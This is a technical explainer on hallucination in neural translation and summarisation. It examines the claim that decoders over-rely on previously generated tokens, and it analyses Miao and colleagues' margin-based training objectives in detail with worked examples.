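# Hallucination in conditional text generation: decoder overconfidence and over-reliance on previously generated tokens

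## How text is generated from a source, and what counts as hallucination

Conditional text generation produces text from an input, called the source, such as a sentence to translate, a document to summarise or an image to describe. Neural networks predict the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The result is usually fluent, but parts of it may have no basis in the source. Researchers call this unsupported content hallucination. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the example of a machine translation that invents instructions for taking a medicine, which could endanger a patient's life.

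A model bases each prediction on both the source and the text it has already written. One explanation of hallucination is that the model relies too heavily on its own text and neglects the source. In *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation*, Miao, Meng and colleagues (2021) argue that translation models do this, and they call it overconfidence of the language model. The name is a little unfortunate because "overconfidence" in machine learning usually means that a model's probabilities are too high, which is a different problem.

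### Predicting one token at a time

Call the source x and the output y, with tokens y₁ to y_T. A conditional model, meaning one that predicts from both the source and the earlier output, gives the whole output a probability by multiplying one probability per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)

The tokens that come before the predicted one are the prefix. The equation is exact, since it only restates the chain rule of probability.

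*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) gives the example of the German sentence "Wir haben ihn gefunden". The reference, a human translation used as the standard, is "We found him." The model computes the probability of "We" from the German alone, of "found" from the German and "We", of "him" from the German and "We found", and of the full stop from the German and all three words. The source matters more at some of these steps than at others. After "We found", English allows "him", "nothing", "a solution" and many other continuations, so the German "ihn" is needed to narrow the choice. After "We found him", a full stop is a reasonable guess even without the German. Wang and Sennrich's baseline model, trained on medical text, produced "Do not pass it", in which each word follows naturally from the words before it but none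 translates any part of the source.

Dropping x from each factor leaves a prefix-only language model, which predicts the next token only from the earlier output. Miao and colleagues compare the probabilities that the models with and without x assign to the same reference token. They call the difference the margin and base their training method on it.

### How the source reaches the prediction

Most systems in this literature are Transformers, the type of network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. In the original design, an encoder turns the source into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder uses those vectors and the prefix to predict the next token.

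Both halves rely on attention, an operation that builds a new vector for one position as a weighted sum of vectors from other positions. The position under construction supplies a query vector, and each position that it can draw on supplies a key and a value. The network takes the dot product of the query with every key and divides it by the square root of the key's dimension. A softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the weights multiply the values. In matrix form, with d_k for the dimension of the keys:

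Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Each decoder layer applies attention twice. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the output side, and a mask blocks later positions so that only the prefix is used. In cross-attention, the queries come from the decoder, while the keys and values come from the encoder. Cross-attention is the only path from the source to the prediction. Removing it turns the decoder into a prefix-only language model, which is how Miao and colleagues built theirs.

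Most large language models have no separate encoder. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this decoder-only design as the dominant one. It joins the source and the prefix into one sequence and processes both with a single self-attention mechanism. *Is Encoder-Decoder Redundant for Neural Machine Translation?* (2022) identifies blocks of the single attention matrix that correspond to encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and cross-attention. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), separate cross-attention remains relevant in translation and summarisation models such as T5 and BART, and in multimodal models where an image encoder supplies the keys and values.

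In an encoder-decoder model, cross-attention weights sum to one over the source tokens alone. In a decoder-only model, the source tokens share that total with the output generated so far, which grows at every step. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?*, call the resulting decline in attention to the source the attention degeneration problem. With N source tokens and i output tokens, the average weight on a source token is 1/N under cross-attention and 1/(N + i) in a decoder-only model. For 20 source tokens and 80 output tokens, these averages are 1/20 and 1/100.

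Their theorem compares upper bounds on how sensitive the attention output is to the source, and it assumes that every position is equally likely to receive attention. A trained model can learn to keep its attention weight on the source, so the theorem describes a tendency of the architecture, not how any given model behaves. Cross-attention also does not guarantee that the source influences the output, because the decoder adds the cross-attention result to a vector that already carries information from the prefix, and later layers can use either.

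### Training and search

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss on pairs of sources and references. For each pair, the loss is the sum over all positions of −log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_t₋₁, x), so it is small when the model gives every reference token a high probability. The prefix y₁, …, y_t₋₁ comes from the reference, not from the model. In the German example, the model has to predict "him" after "We found", even if its own second word would have been "have". This is called teacher forcing, which *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) credits to Williams and Zipser in 1989. It is fast because a Transformer can process all positions of a known reference in parallel.

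When the model is in use, it has no reference text and must continue from its own tokens. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) gave the resulting problem its usual name, exposure bias, in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The model is trained on correct prefixes but generates from its own, possibly wrong, prefixes. Since the training data never contained the model's own mistakes, one wrong token can lead to more.

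An early remedy was to include some of the model's own mistakes in training. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposes choosing at random, at each training step, between the true previous token and one sampled from the model, and using the model's tokens more often as training goes on. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that the training targets can then be wrong, because they still follow the reference word by word. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is the reference's fifth word, so the procedure teaches the model to write "walk" again.

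A trained model gives probabilities, and a search procedure turns them into text. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step, which can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose that after "We" the model gives "have" a probability of 0.5 and "found" 0.4. Greedy search takes "have". If the most probable next token then has a probability of 0.5, the pair has a probability of 0.25. If "him" has a probability of 0.9 after "found", "found him" has a higher probability, 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the k most probable partial outputs at each step, so with k = 2 it would keep both "have" and "found". According to Ranzato and colleagues, beam search usually gains one or two points of BLEU, a quality score explained below, but takes at least k times the computation.

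### Kinds of hallucination

Translation researchers mostly reserve the word for severe cases. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, separated detached output, which is fluent but completely inadequate as a translation, from oscillatory output, which repeats itself. They also kept natural hallucinations apart from those that researchers provoke by altering the source, for instance by inserting a stray word at its beginning. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, found that many fluent hallucinations keep some trace of the source, and so they divided the detached type in two. Their German-English examples show the resulting categories:

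- Fully detached: the source invites guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and enjoy the view. The output is "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
- Strongly detached: the source complains that bus and underground tickets cost too much, especially in Stockholm. The output describes a hotel in central Stockholm, so the city is all that survives.
- Oscillatory: the source defines the term aporia. The output is "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

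Guerreiro and colleagues do not count omissions or mistranslated names as hallucinations. They consider a wrong name a failed attempt to translate something in the source. Ji and colleagues, however, list a translation in which "Mike" becomes "Jerry" as a hallucination, while Wang and Sennrich require the output to be at least partly fluent as well as unrelated to the source. Hallucination rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

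Summarisation research usually classifies unsupported content by where it comes from. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls an error intrinsic if it misuses material from the source and extrinsic if it adds material that cannot be inferred from the source. One article in the study reports that Zac Goldsmith will stand for mayor of London, probably against Sadiq Khan. A summary that calls Khan a former mayor makes an intrinsic error, because the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not say he held it. A summary about "Nigel Goldsmith" makes an extrinsic error, because the name Nigel does not appear in the article. Ji and colleagues use slightly different definitions, in which intrinsic content contradicts the source and extrinsic content can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it.

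Extrinsic content can be true. Another summary of the same article correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, which the article did not mention. Faithfulness (agreement with the source) therefore differs from factuality (agreement with the world). Faithful output can also be false, as when a model accurately translates a false sentence. Over-reliance on the prefix is a theory about faithfulness, because it concerns whether the source determined the token, regardless of whether the output is true.

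Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark hallucinated words in summaries that four systems generated from 500 BBC articles. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained such words. Most of the errors were extrinsic, and more than 90% of the extrinsic ones were false. Hallucinated words also appeared in 77% of the human-written references, because journalists add background that the article leaves out. Only 7% of the references contained intrinsic errors, compared with 17% to 20% of the systems' summaries. The high extrinsic rate in the references complicates any theory that attributes hallucination to the decoder, since teacher forcing trains the model to reproduce such additions.

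### Measuring quality and faithfulness

The standard automatic scores compare the output with a reference, without using the source. BLEU, the usual score in translation, measures the proportion of the output's word sequences, normally one to four words long, that also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the proportions for each length and penalises output that is too short. ROUGE, the usual score in summarisation, mostly measures how much of the reference the output recovers. ROUGE-2, for example, measures the proportion of the reference's two-word sequences that also occur in the output.

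Human raters can judge a translation's adequacy (how much of the source's meaning it conveys) separately from its fluency. Wang and Sennrich used a three-step scale for each and counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. Their raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.54 for adequacy and 0.44 for fluency.

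Automatic faithfulness metrics compare the output with the source. Some use an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. Others generate questions from the output and check whether the answers match those found in the source, or extract facts from both texts and match them. For image captions, CHAIR measures the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture. Ji and colleagues also describe a method that flags a token as hallucinated when a language model given only the preceding tokens predicts it better than a model also given the source. Miao and colleagues turned a similar comparison into a training objective.

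These metrics vary a lot in how well they match human judgments of faithfulness. On the BBC summaries, Maynez and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.43 for entailment, 0.16 to 0.20 for ROUGE, and only 0.04 for question answering. Even entailment is easy to game, because a summary that copies the article's first sentence will always pass.

An average over a whole test set can also obscure hallucinations when they are rare. Guerreiro and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 0.2% to 2% of translations are hallucinations when the input is the kind of text the model was trained on. At those rates, a system would produce between 6 and 60 hallucinations on a common English-German test set of 3,003 sentences. If none of them shared any word sequence with its reference, a system that would otherwise score 27.3 BLEU, as Vaswani and colleagues' base model did, would lose roughly 0.05 to 0.55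 points. Slightly better word choice in the other sentences could offset a loss of that size.

BLEU can mislead because it can rise even as hallucinations become more common. Wang and Sennrich tested a translation model on subject areas far from its training data. When they widened the beam from 1 to 4, BLEU rose from 10.6 to 11.2, while the share of hallucinated translations rose from 27% to 33%. At a beam size of 50, the share reached 39% and BLEU fell to 9.4.

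Scoring each sentence separately still misses hallucinations if the score detects them poorly. Several earlier studies counted a translation as a hallucination when its overlap with the reference fell below 1%. Guerreiro and colleagues applied that rule to about 1.3 million German-English translations, using the character-based score chrF2. The rule flagged two, although professional translators found 294 hallucinations among 3,415 suspicious cases from the same collection.

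## The argument that the decoder follows its own output

A hallucinated translation usually reads well, so the model has kept its command of the output language and lost only its link to the source. The over-reliance account explains this combination with an argument in five steps:

1. The decoder contains an implicit language model. It receives the prefix at every position, and from millions of sentences it learns which words tend to follow which. No separable part of the network does this job, so Miao and colleagues had to train an auxiliary language model to represent it.
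2. The prefix often predicts the next token well. After "is fond", to take an example from Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Context Gates for Neural Machine Translation*, the word "of" is almost certain whatever the source.
3. Training therefore rewards use of the prefix. The loss falls whenever the reference token becomes more probable, regardless of which input made it so.
4. Where the prefix and the source point to different tokens, the prefix can win.
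5. The wrong token then joins the prefix and makes further wrong tokens more probable. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, describe a biography in which the model picks "doctor" for a historical figure who was a lawyer and then builds a fabricated life story on that word.

Few people dispute that decoders learn the statistics of the output language, or that these statistics help. The argument is weakest when it concludes from this that the prefix will override the source, because the same loss also rewards use of the source. If the prefix alone gives the reference token a probability of 0.9, the loss at that position is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and using the source can reduce it by at most that much. If the prefix alone gives the token a probability of 0.05, the loss is about 3.0, and using the source can remove nearly all of it. Training therefore creates the strongest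 incentive to use the source at the positions where neglecting it would cause a hallucination. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the model matches the true conditional distribution, which has no bias towards the prefix.

Anyone making this argument therefore has to explain why real training falls short of that ideal. One reason may be that patterns within the output language are easier to learn than the mapping from the source. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained English-Spanish systems on increasing fractions of a corpus of 386 million words. With 1/1024 of the data, the neural system translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into a Spanish phrase about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. With 1/512, the Spanish words for "strategy" and "election"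 appeared, and from 1/64 the translations were respectable. This order is consistent with the model learning fluency first, but a single sentence is weak evidence. Another reason may be exposure bias, which Wang and Sennrich hold partly responsible for hallucinations. Exposure bias means that the model never learned what to do after its own mistake.

### Splitting a prediction into two terms

Write h for the prefix, x for the source and y for a possible next token. Then

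log p(y | x, h) = log p(y | h) + pmi(y; x | h)

The last term is the pointwise mutual information of y and x given h, defined as log [p(y | x, h) / p(y | h)]. It is positive if the source makes the token more probable than the prefix alone does, zero if the source makes no difference, and negative if the source makes it less probable. Miao and colleagues' margin is the difference between the same two probabilities.

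The identity follows from the definition, so it holds for every model, even a perfect one, and cannot show an imbalance. But we can use it to describe an imbalance precisely, by multiplying the mutual information by a weight a and rescaling the results so that the probabilities again sum to one. A weight of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, and a weight below 1 means the source influences the prediction less than it should.

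*Towards Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a language model tends to write the common phrase "score the winner" where the article calls for the rarer "score the second highest". Suppose the prefix alone gives "winner" a probability of 0.60 and "second highest" 0.05, treating each as a single token, and the source favours the correct phrase by 30 to 1. The prefix favours "winner" by 12 to 1, so the combined odds are 30 to 12, or 2.5 to 1, for the correct phrase, which gives it a 71% probability between the two candidates.

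If the source has a weight of 0.5, its odds are raised to the power 0.5 and fall from 30 to about 5.5. The combined odds become 5.5 to 12, which gives the correct phrase a probability of 31%. The wrong phrase becomes more likely than the correct one when the weight falls below about 0.73, so a model can use most of the evidence in the source and still write the wrong phrase. If the prefix had favoured neither phrase, the correct one would have had a probability of 85% at a weight of 0.5. Over-reliance of this kind should therefore produce errors mainly where a common phrase competes with a rarer correct one.

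The example gives two reasons not to treat every such error as over-reliance. Even when the source has full weight, "winner" keeps a probability of 29%, so a system that samples its output at random would write it fairly often even if it weighted the source and its earlier output correctly. And if a model gave the source full weight but represented it poorly, so that the source favoured the correct phrase by only 5.5 to 1, the result would also be 31%. The output alone therefore cannot show whether the decoder underweighted the source or the encoder represented it badly. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022) suggests instead that a model falls back on text that is probable without the source when it is uncertain.

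### How much reliance is too much

A model needs its prefix to write a sentence. Some output words have no counterpart in the source, such as English articles in a translation from Chinese. The form of a verb depends on the subject already written, and when a word consists of several tokens, the first tokens often determine the rest. Tu and colleagues conclude that content words should depend more on the source and function words more on the prefix. Miao and colleagues similarly say that a small margin on a determiner, such as "the", is not a sign of overconfidence.

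The prefix also matters for adequacy, because the decoder uses it to track how much of the source it has already covered. Tu and colleagues showed this by scaling the source and prefix inputs of a recurrent translation model, an older design that carries the prefix forward in a single state vector. Halving the source input made translations shorter, and on 200 sentences human judges found them more fluent but less adequate. One Chinese sentence reported Guangdong's high-tech exports for the first two months of the year. With the source input halved, the translation omitted the two-month period and gave the value as 58 billion dollars instead of 3.76 billion. Halving the prefix input was worse, with most translations running to the length limit of three times the source length. The translation of the exports sentence ended up repeating "the export of" over and over. Some source words were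 translated repeatedly and others not at all.

The experiment shows that weakening the source can produce fluent, unfaithful text, but not that an unaltered model hallucinates for that reason. It also rules out the simple remedy of reducing the prefix's influence everywhere.

Saying that a decoder relies "too much" on the prefix therefore requires a standard. In the identity, that standard is a weight of 1, but researchers can't measure the weight against the true conditional distribution because nobody can observe it. In practice, they have to identify tokens that the source should have determined, such as a name or a number, and show that the prefix determined them instead.

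### Attention, contribution and dependence

Discussions of over-reliance often run together three claims about how a model neglects its source:

- Low attention: the attention weights on source tokens are small. In an encoder-decoder model, where these weights always sum to one, the claim is instead that they fall on uninformative tokens such as punctuation.
- Low source contribution: an attribution method, which divides the credit for a prediction among the input tokens, gives the source little of it. In the method of Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, the shares of source and prefix add up to 1.
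- Low source dependence: the distribution over next tokens hardly changes when the experimenter removes the source.

Attention is a poor guide to the other two because a weight shows which position the decoder draws information from, but not what the vector there contains. Koehn and Knowles compared the most attended source word with the word that a standard alignment tool matched to each output word. The two agreed for 72% to 78% of words in five translation directions, but for only 15% from German to English, where in their example the attention was consistently one position off. The German-English translations were still good, because the encoder had mixed information from the entire sentence into every position, so a neighbouring position could supply what the decoder needed. Attention to the end-of-sentence marker also needs cautious interpretation, since Voita and colleagues found that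 this token contributed more than any other source token to ordinary translations.

The source's contribution to a token's score can also differ from how much the token's probability depends on the source. A model gives each candidate token a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Suppose the choice is between "him" and "her", the prefix adds 8 points to each, and the source adds 2 points to "him". The source supplies only a fifth of the score for "him", but removing it cuts the probability of "him" from 88% to 50%. Now suppose the prefix adds 3 points to "him" and 1 to "her", while the source adds 5 to both. The source supplies 63% of the score for "him", but removing it leaves the probability at 88%.

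Low dependence on the source at a single position can also be harmless because the source may already have influenced that token through the prefix. If a model summarising an article about Sadiq Khan has correctly used the article to write "Sadiq", it hardly needs the article again to write "Khan". A low source contribution is also normal late in a sentence. The source's share is 100% for the first token, when no prefix exists, and Voita and colleagues found that it usually declines as the prefix grows.

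### Following the prefix and recalling stored facts

Large language models complicate this argument because their weights store many facts about the world. For example, an article might report that a company has moved its head office from London to Leeds, and the summary so far might read "The company, based in". A model might continue with "London" because London often follows "based in", which would be reliance on the prefix. It might also write "London" because its training data linked this company to London, in which case the error comes from an outdated fact stored in its weights. Replacing the company's name with an invented one would help distinguish these causes, because the error should persist if it came from the phrase and disappear if it came from the name.

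The identity does not make this distinction. What the model has stored about a name counts toward the prefix-only term p(y | h) if the name is in the prefix, and toward the mutual information if the name is only in the source. The summary of the London mayoral election that gave the year as 2016, which the article never mentioned, may be an example of the second case. The model would have been very unlikely to write about that election without the article, so output that depends heavily on the source can still contain details the source does not support.

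*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the output deviates from the user's input, from previously generated text or from factual knowledge. If the decoder relies too heavily on what it has already generated, its output should deviate from the input but stay consistent with the earlier text.

### How the idea developed

*Regularized Context Gates on Transformer for Machine Translation* (2019) explains that statistical translation systems, which preceded neural ones, used a translation model to handle the source and a separate language model to handle the output. Neural systems learn both jobs in one network, which improves translation but makes the balance between source and output hard to control.

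Tu and colleagues were early to connect this change with unfaithful output. They argued that the neural decoder, as a stronger language model than those in statistical systems, gives the prefix more influence and so produces fluent but inadequate translations. Their remedy, the context gate, uses the source and the prefix to compute a vector z of values between 0 and 1 at every step. The decoder multiplies its source input by z and its prefix input by 1 − z. Gates raised BLEU by an average of 2.3 points in Chinese-English translation. This gain shows that an adjustable balance helps, but it does not establish that ungated models lean towards the prefix, because a gate can move the balance in either direction. *Regularized Context Gates on Transformer for Machine Translation* applied the method to Transformers and linked a third of their remaining translation errors to poor control of the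 source and prefix contexts.

Koehn and Knowles gave the best-known early examples of the symptom. They fed the German for "Look around you" to systems trained on other kinds of text. A system trained on software manuals and similar material produced "Switches to paused", and one trained on translations of the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." A statistical system trained on medical text left words untranslated, as in "Schaue by dich around", so readers could at least see that something had gone wrong. Koehn and Knowles attribute the failures to a general lack of robustness to unfamiliar conditions, and suggest training that goes beyond predicting single words after perfect prefixes. They do not propose that the decoder ignores the encoder and samples from its language model, although later authors credit them with that idea.

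*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), by Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, brought the mechanism closer to a testable form. The paper is usually cited under the name of another author, Katherine Lee. The researchers provoked translations "completely untethered from the source material" and found signs of them in the attention weights and the decoder's stability. According to Voita and colleagues, almost all the attention had settled on punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker. Raunak and colleagues describe attempts to base a remedy on decoder instability as inconclusive.

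By 2020, Voita and colleagues were describing excessive influence of the prefix as the usual explanation of hallucination. Weng, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Enhancing Faithfulness for Neural Machine Translation*, treated it as one of three possible causes. Parts of the source may be hard to encode, the decoder may fail to fetch the right information from the encoder, or a dominant language model may push the decoder towards common words. They added a training task for each cause and tested each task separately on English-German translation, where the baseline scored 27.37 BLEU. The language-model task, which penalises the model for ranking its own word above the reference word, raised the score to 27.89, the encoder task to 28.00 and the attention task to 27.70. BLEU does not count hallucinations, but these results give no reason to single out the language model.

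Miao and colleagues made the stronger claim a year later. They call over-reliance on the prefix "the main reason" for hallucination in their abstract, but only "one important reason" in their introduction. Chen and colleagues applied Miao and colleagues' margin to summarisation, and attributed intrinsic errors mainly to poor understanding of the document and extrinsic errors to the language model. This split is too simple, because a model trained on references like the BBC summaries could also learn to add material that is not in the document, without giving its prefix too much weight.

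Recent surveys of large language models state the idea less clearly. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, keep part of it when they write that next-token prediction puts local fluency ahead of overall factual consistency. Lamba and colleagues likewise describe decoder-only models as prone to fluent but ungrounded continuations. Their formulas for decoding, however, condition each token only on "the preceding sequence", which in a decoder-only model includes both the source and the model's own output, so the notation does not distinguish following the source from following the prefix.

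The meaning of "overconfidence" has also changed. Lamba and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues for the finding that language models can be internally confident of falsehoods, and Pesaranghader and Li use the word in its usual sense. But a model can rely too heavily on the prefix and still be perfectly calibrated. For example, a language model conditioned only on the prefix may give "winner" a probability of 60%, and "winner" may be correct in exactly 60% of the articles where that prefix occurs. This model is not overconfident in the usual sense, even though it does not use the source at all.

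## How the margin-based token-level objective works

Miao and colleagues start with a translation model and a prefix-only language model, and record the probability each assigns to every token of a reference translation. They then fine-tune the translation model with an extra loss that depends on the difference between the two probabilities. This is the margin-based token-level objective (MTO). A second version, the margin-based sentence-level objective (MSO), also skips training pairs that look mismatched.

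### The margin

Let p be the translation model's probability for the reference token, given the source and the prefix. Let q be the language model's probability for the same token, given only the prefix. The margin is

Δ = p − q

and lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that q is 0.05 for "him" after "We found", and that p is 0.90 because the translation model also has the German "ihn". The margin is 0.85. Miao and colleagues take a large margin as a sign that the language model is not overconfident. A medium margin means that it may be slightly overconfident, and a small one that the translation model may have degraded into a language model.

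However, a small margin is ambiguous. Since p cannot exceed 1, the margin cannot exceed 1 − q, so even a perfect model has a small margin on a token that the prefix makes nearly certain. If q is 0.90 for the full stop after "We found him", the margin is at most 0.10. Many determiners are also predictable from the prefix, although Miao and colleagues add that enlarging the margin on a determiner can still improve the model. A margin is also small when both probabilities are low, for example when p is 0.04 and q is 0.03, and in that case the translation model may well have neglected the source. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction for summarisation, where the two models may agree because both predict well or because the summariser has followed a poor language model.

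Negative margins are harder to explain with this theory. A model that ignored the source completely would behave like the language model, so its margin would be about zero. In the earlier example of "winner" and "second highest", halving the weight of the source lowered the correct phrase's probability from 71% to 31%. The prefix alone gives that phrase about 8%, so the margin falls from about 0.6 to about 0.2 but stays positive.

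A clearly negative margin means the reference token became less probable once the source was available. The translation model may have misinterpreted the source, the reference may not be a translation of it, or the auxiliary language model may just be better at predicting that token. Miao and colleagues describe the margin as negatively correlated with overconfidence, but this makes sense only for margins above zero.

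### The margin loss

MTO adds up a loss over all tokens of the reference:

L_M = Σ (1 − p) M(Δ)

M is a decreasing function, so a larger margin gives a smaller loss. Miao and colleagues tried four versions of M, all of which equal 0.5 when the margin is zero. The table gives each formula and its steepness, obtained by differentiation, at three sizes of margin. The steepness is the same for positive and negative margins of equal size.

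| Form | M(Δ) | Steepness at 0.2 | At 0.5 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (1 − Δ)/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cube | (1 − Δ³)/2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Quintic | (1 − Δ⁵)/2 | 0.004 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Log, with α = 10 | (1/α) log[(1 − Δ)/(1 + Δ)] + 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

The quintic form is almost flat in the middle and steep at the ends. It gave the best BLEU score of the four, and Miao and colleagues used it in their main experiments. They speculate that most of the room for improvement lies at margins between −0.5 and 0.5, where the small slope allows finer updates. Chen and colleagues later used the quintic loss for summarisation.

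A small margin can occur when p and q are both high or both low, and the factor 1 − p helps distinguish the two cases. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.90, the margin and the weight are both 0.05. If p is 0.10 and q is 0.05, the margin is the same but the weight is 0.90, so the second token adds 18 times as much to the loss. Miao and colleagues reason that the model has already learned the first token and urgently needs to improve on the second.

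The full objective is the ordinary cross-entropy loss plus λ times the margin loss:

L_MTO = L_CE + λ L_M

λ is 5 for English-German and 8 for English-French and Chinese-English, chosen because these values gave the best BLEU on validation data. On all three tasks, values between 5 and 10 worked better than values outside that range.

### Two training stages

In the first stage, the translation model and the auxiliary language model train together for 150,000 steps. Their joint loss is the translation model's cross-entropy plus 0.01 times the language model's. The auxiliary model's loss levels off after about 80,000 steps. The two models share an embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and a final linear layer, which turns the decoder's last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Sharing them saves parameters, and Miao and colleagues hope it also makes the auxiliary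 model resemble the language model implicit in the decoder.

In the second stage, the translation model trains for another 150,000 steps on the full objective. The auxiliary model stays fixed and only supplies q. Miao and colleagues also tried training it further and got similar results. They discard the auxiliary model after training, so the finished system translates as fast as an ordinary one. Simple Fusion, an earlier method that also combines a translation model with a language model, is slower because it needs both models during translation.

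With the auxiliary language model fixed, q is constant for each token, so the translation model can increase the margin only by raising p. It may do this by making better use of the source or by learning to use the prefix better than the language model does. The margin loss rewards both equally, so the objective contains no direct penalty for relying on the prefix. The language model affects training only by changing how strongly the loss pushes p upwards at each token.

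### How much the language model affects training

Miao and colleagues do not calculate how large this effect is, but their formula determines it. With the quintic form and a constant q, differentiating one token's margin loss gives

dL/dp = −(1 − Δ⁵)/2 − (5/2)(1 − p)Δ⁴

The derivative is never positive, so minimising the loss always pushes p up, with a strength equal to the derivative's size. The first term arises because the weight 1 − p shrinks as p grows, and the second comes from the slope of the margin function. For the linear form, the derivative is −(1 − p) − q/2.

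The next table shows the derivative for four combinations of p and q. The "fixed weight" column gives the derivative if the program treats 1 − p as a constant when it computes gradients, which removes the first term.

| p | q | Δ | Quintic | Quintic, fixed weight | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.506 | −0.007 | −0.725 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.503 | −0.003 | −0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.00001 | −0.925 |
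| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −1.59 | −0.92 | −1.35 |

With the quintic form, the language model hardly affects the push for most combinations of p and q. At p = 0.3, raising q from 0.05 to 0.5 weakens the push by less than 1%. The push grows substantially only when q is far above p. At p = 0.1, it is 0.56 when q is 0.5 and 1.59 when q is 0.9. With the linear form, each increase of 0.1 in q adds 0.05 to the push, whatever the values of p and q. If the improvement came from comparison with the language model, the linear form might be expected to do better, but it gained less BLEU than the quintic form. This comparison is suggestive at most, because the two forms also differ in how the push depends on p.

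For small and medium margins, the quintic loss is close to (1 − p)/2, which does not involve a language model. The derivative of cross-entropy is −1/p, and with λ = 8 the margin loss adds about −4. This triples the size of the derivative at p = 0.5, from 2 to 6, but raises it by only a fifth at p = 0.05, from 20 to 24. Relative to ordinary training, MTO therefore puts more emphasis on tokens that the model already predicts moderately well. Miao and colleagues suggest the opposite when they explain the weight, because they consider the size of the loss and leave out the much steeper cross-entropy at low p.

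Other losses can shift the emphasis in this direction without a language model. The anti-focal loss, for example, multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that grows with p. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Conditional Bilingual Mutual Information Based Adaptive Training for Neural Machine Translation* that it raised BLEU by 0.55 points in English-German translation and 0.14 in Chinese-English. A natural control for MTO would replace M(Δ) with the constant 1/2, keeping the weight but removing the language model. Miao and colleagues' ablations do not include this control, so some of MTO's benefit may come from the change of emphasis alone.

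All this assumes that gradients pass through the weight. If the program holds the weight fixed, the quintic loss has almost no effect at small margins and acts mainly where the two models disagree strongly, which would make the language model much more important. The paper does not specify which version the experiments used. Miao, Meng and colleagues' code documentation, *nmt adequacy*, lists options for the margin function, λ and the fixed language model, but none for whether gradients pass through the weight. The code is written in PyTorch, which passes gradients through such a factor unless the programmer prevents it.

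In one of the paper's ablations, removing the weight from the formula eliminated nearly all of MTO's BLEU gain in Chinese-English translation. This is consistent with most of the gain coming from the gradient through the weight, since removing the weight removes that gradient too. But removing the weight also makes the loss push harder on tokens that the model has already learned. At p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, the unweighted quintic loss has a derivative of −1.64, compared with −0.08 for a fixed weight. Training harder on tokens with little left to learn could also have lowered the score.

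### Skipping mismatched training pairs

MTO has its strongest effect on tokens with strongly negative margins, and some of those tokens come from mismatched sentence pairs in the training data. Miao and colleagues give an example from the Chinese-English data. An expert translated the Chinese sentence as "Although they are twins, they are quite different in character", but the English sentence paired with it is a question about how someone's mother kept the peace between two very different men. More than half of the tokens in that question have negative margins. Given the Chinese sentence, the translation model assigns more probability to words such as "although" and "twins", while the language model only has to predict an ordinary English question.

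In a pair like this, the negative margins show that the translation model is using the source. Raising p on these tokens would teach it to write English that the Chinese does not support, which is the behaviour MTO is supposed to prevent. MSO therefore calculates the share of tokens in the reference that have a negative margin:

R = (number of tokens with Δ < 0) / (number of tokens)

If R is below a threshold k, the pair contributes its usual MTO loss. Otherwise it contributes nothing, not even cross-entropy. Miao and colleagues set k to 30% for English-German and Chinese-English and to 40% for English-French, again choosing the values by validation BLEU. At 30%, a pair with a 15-token reference is excluded if five or more of the reference tokens have negative margins. In a sample of 100,000 Chinese-English training pairs, 12.45% of all tokens had negative margins under the jointly trained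 model, so the 30% threshold is more than twice the overall rate.

MSO repeats the test throughout fine-tuning, and the result for a given pair can change. The proportion of skipped pairs rises quickly at first and then levels off. Miao and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the model is getting better at recognising mismatched pairs, but they do not report how many of the skipped pairs were mismatched.

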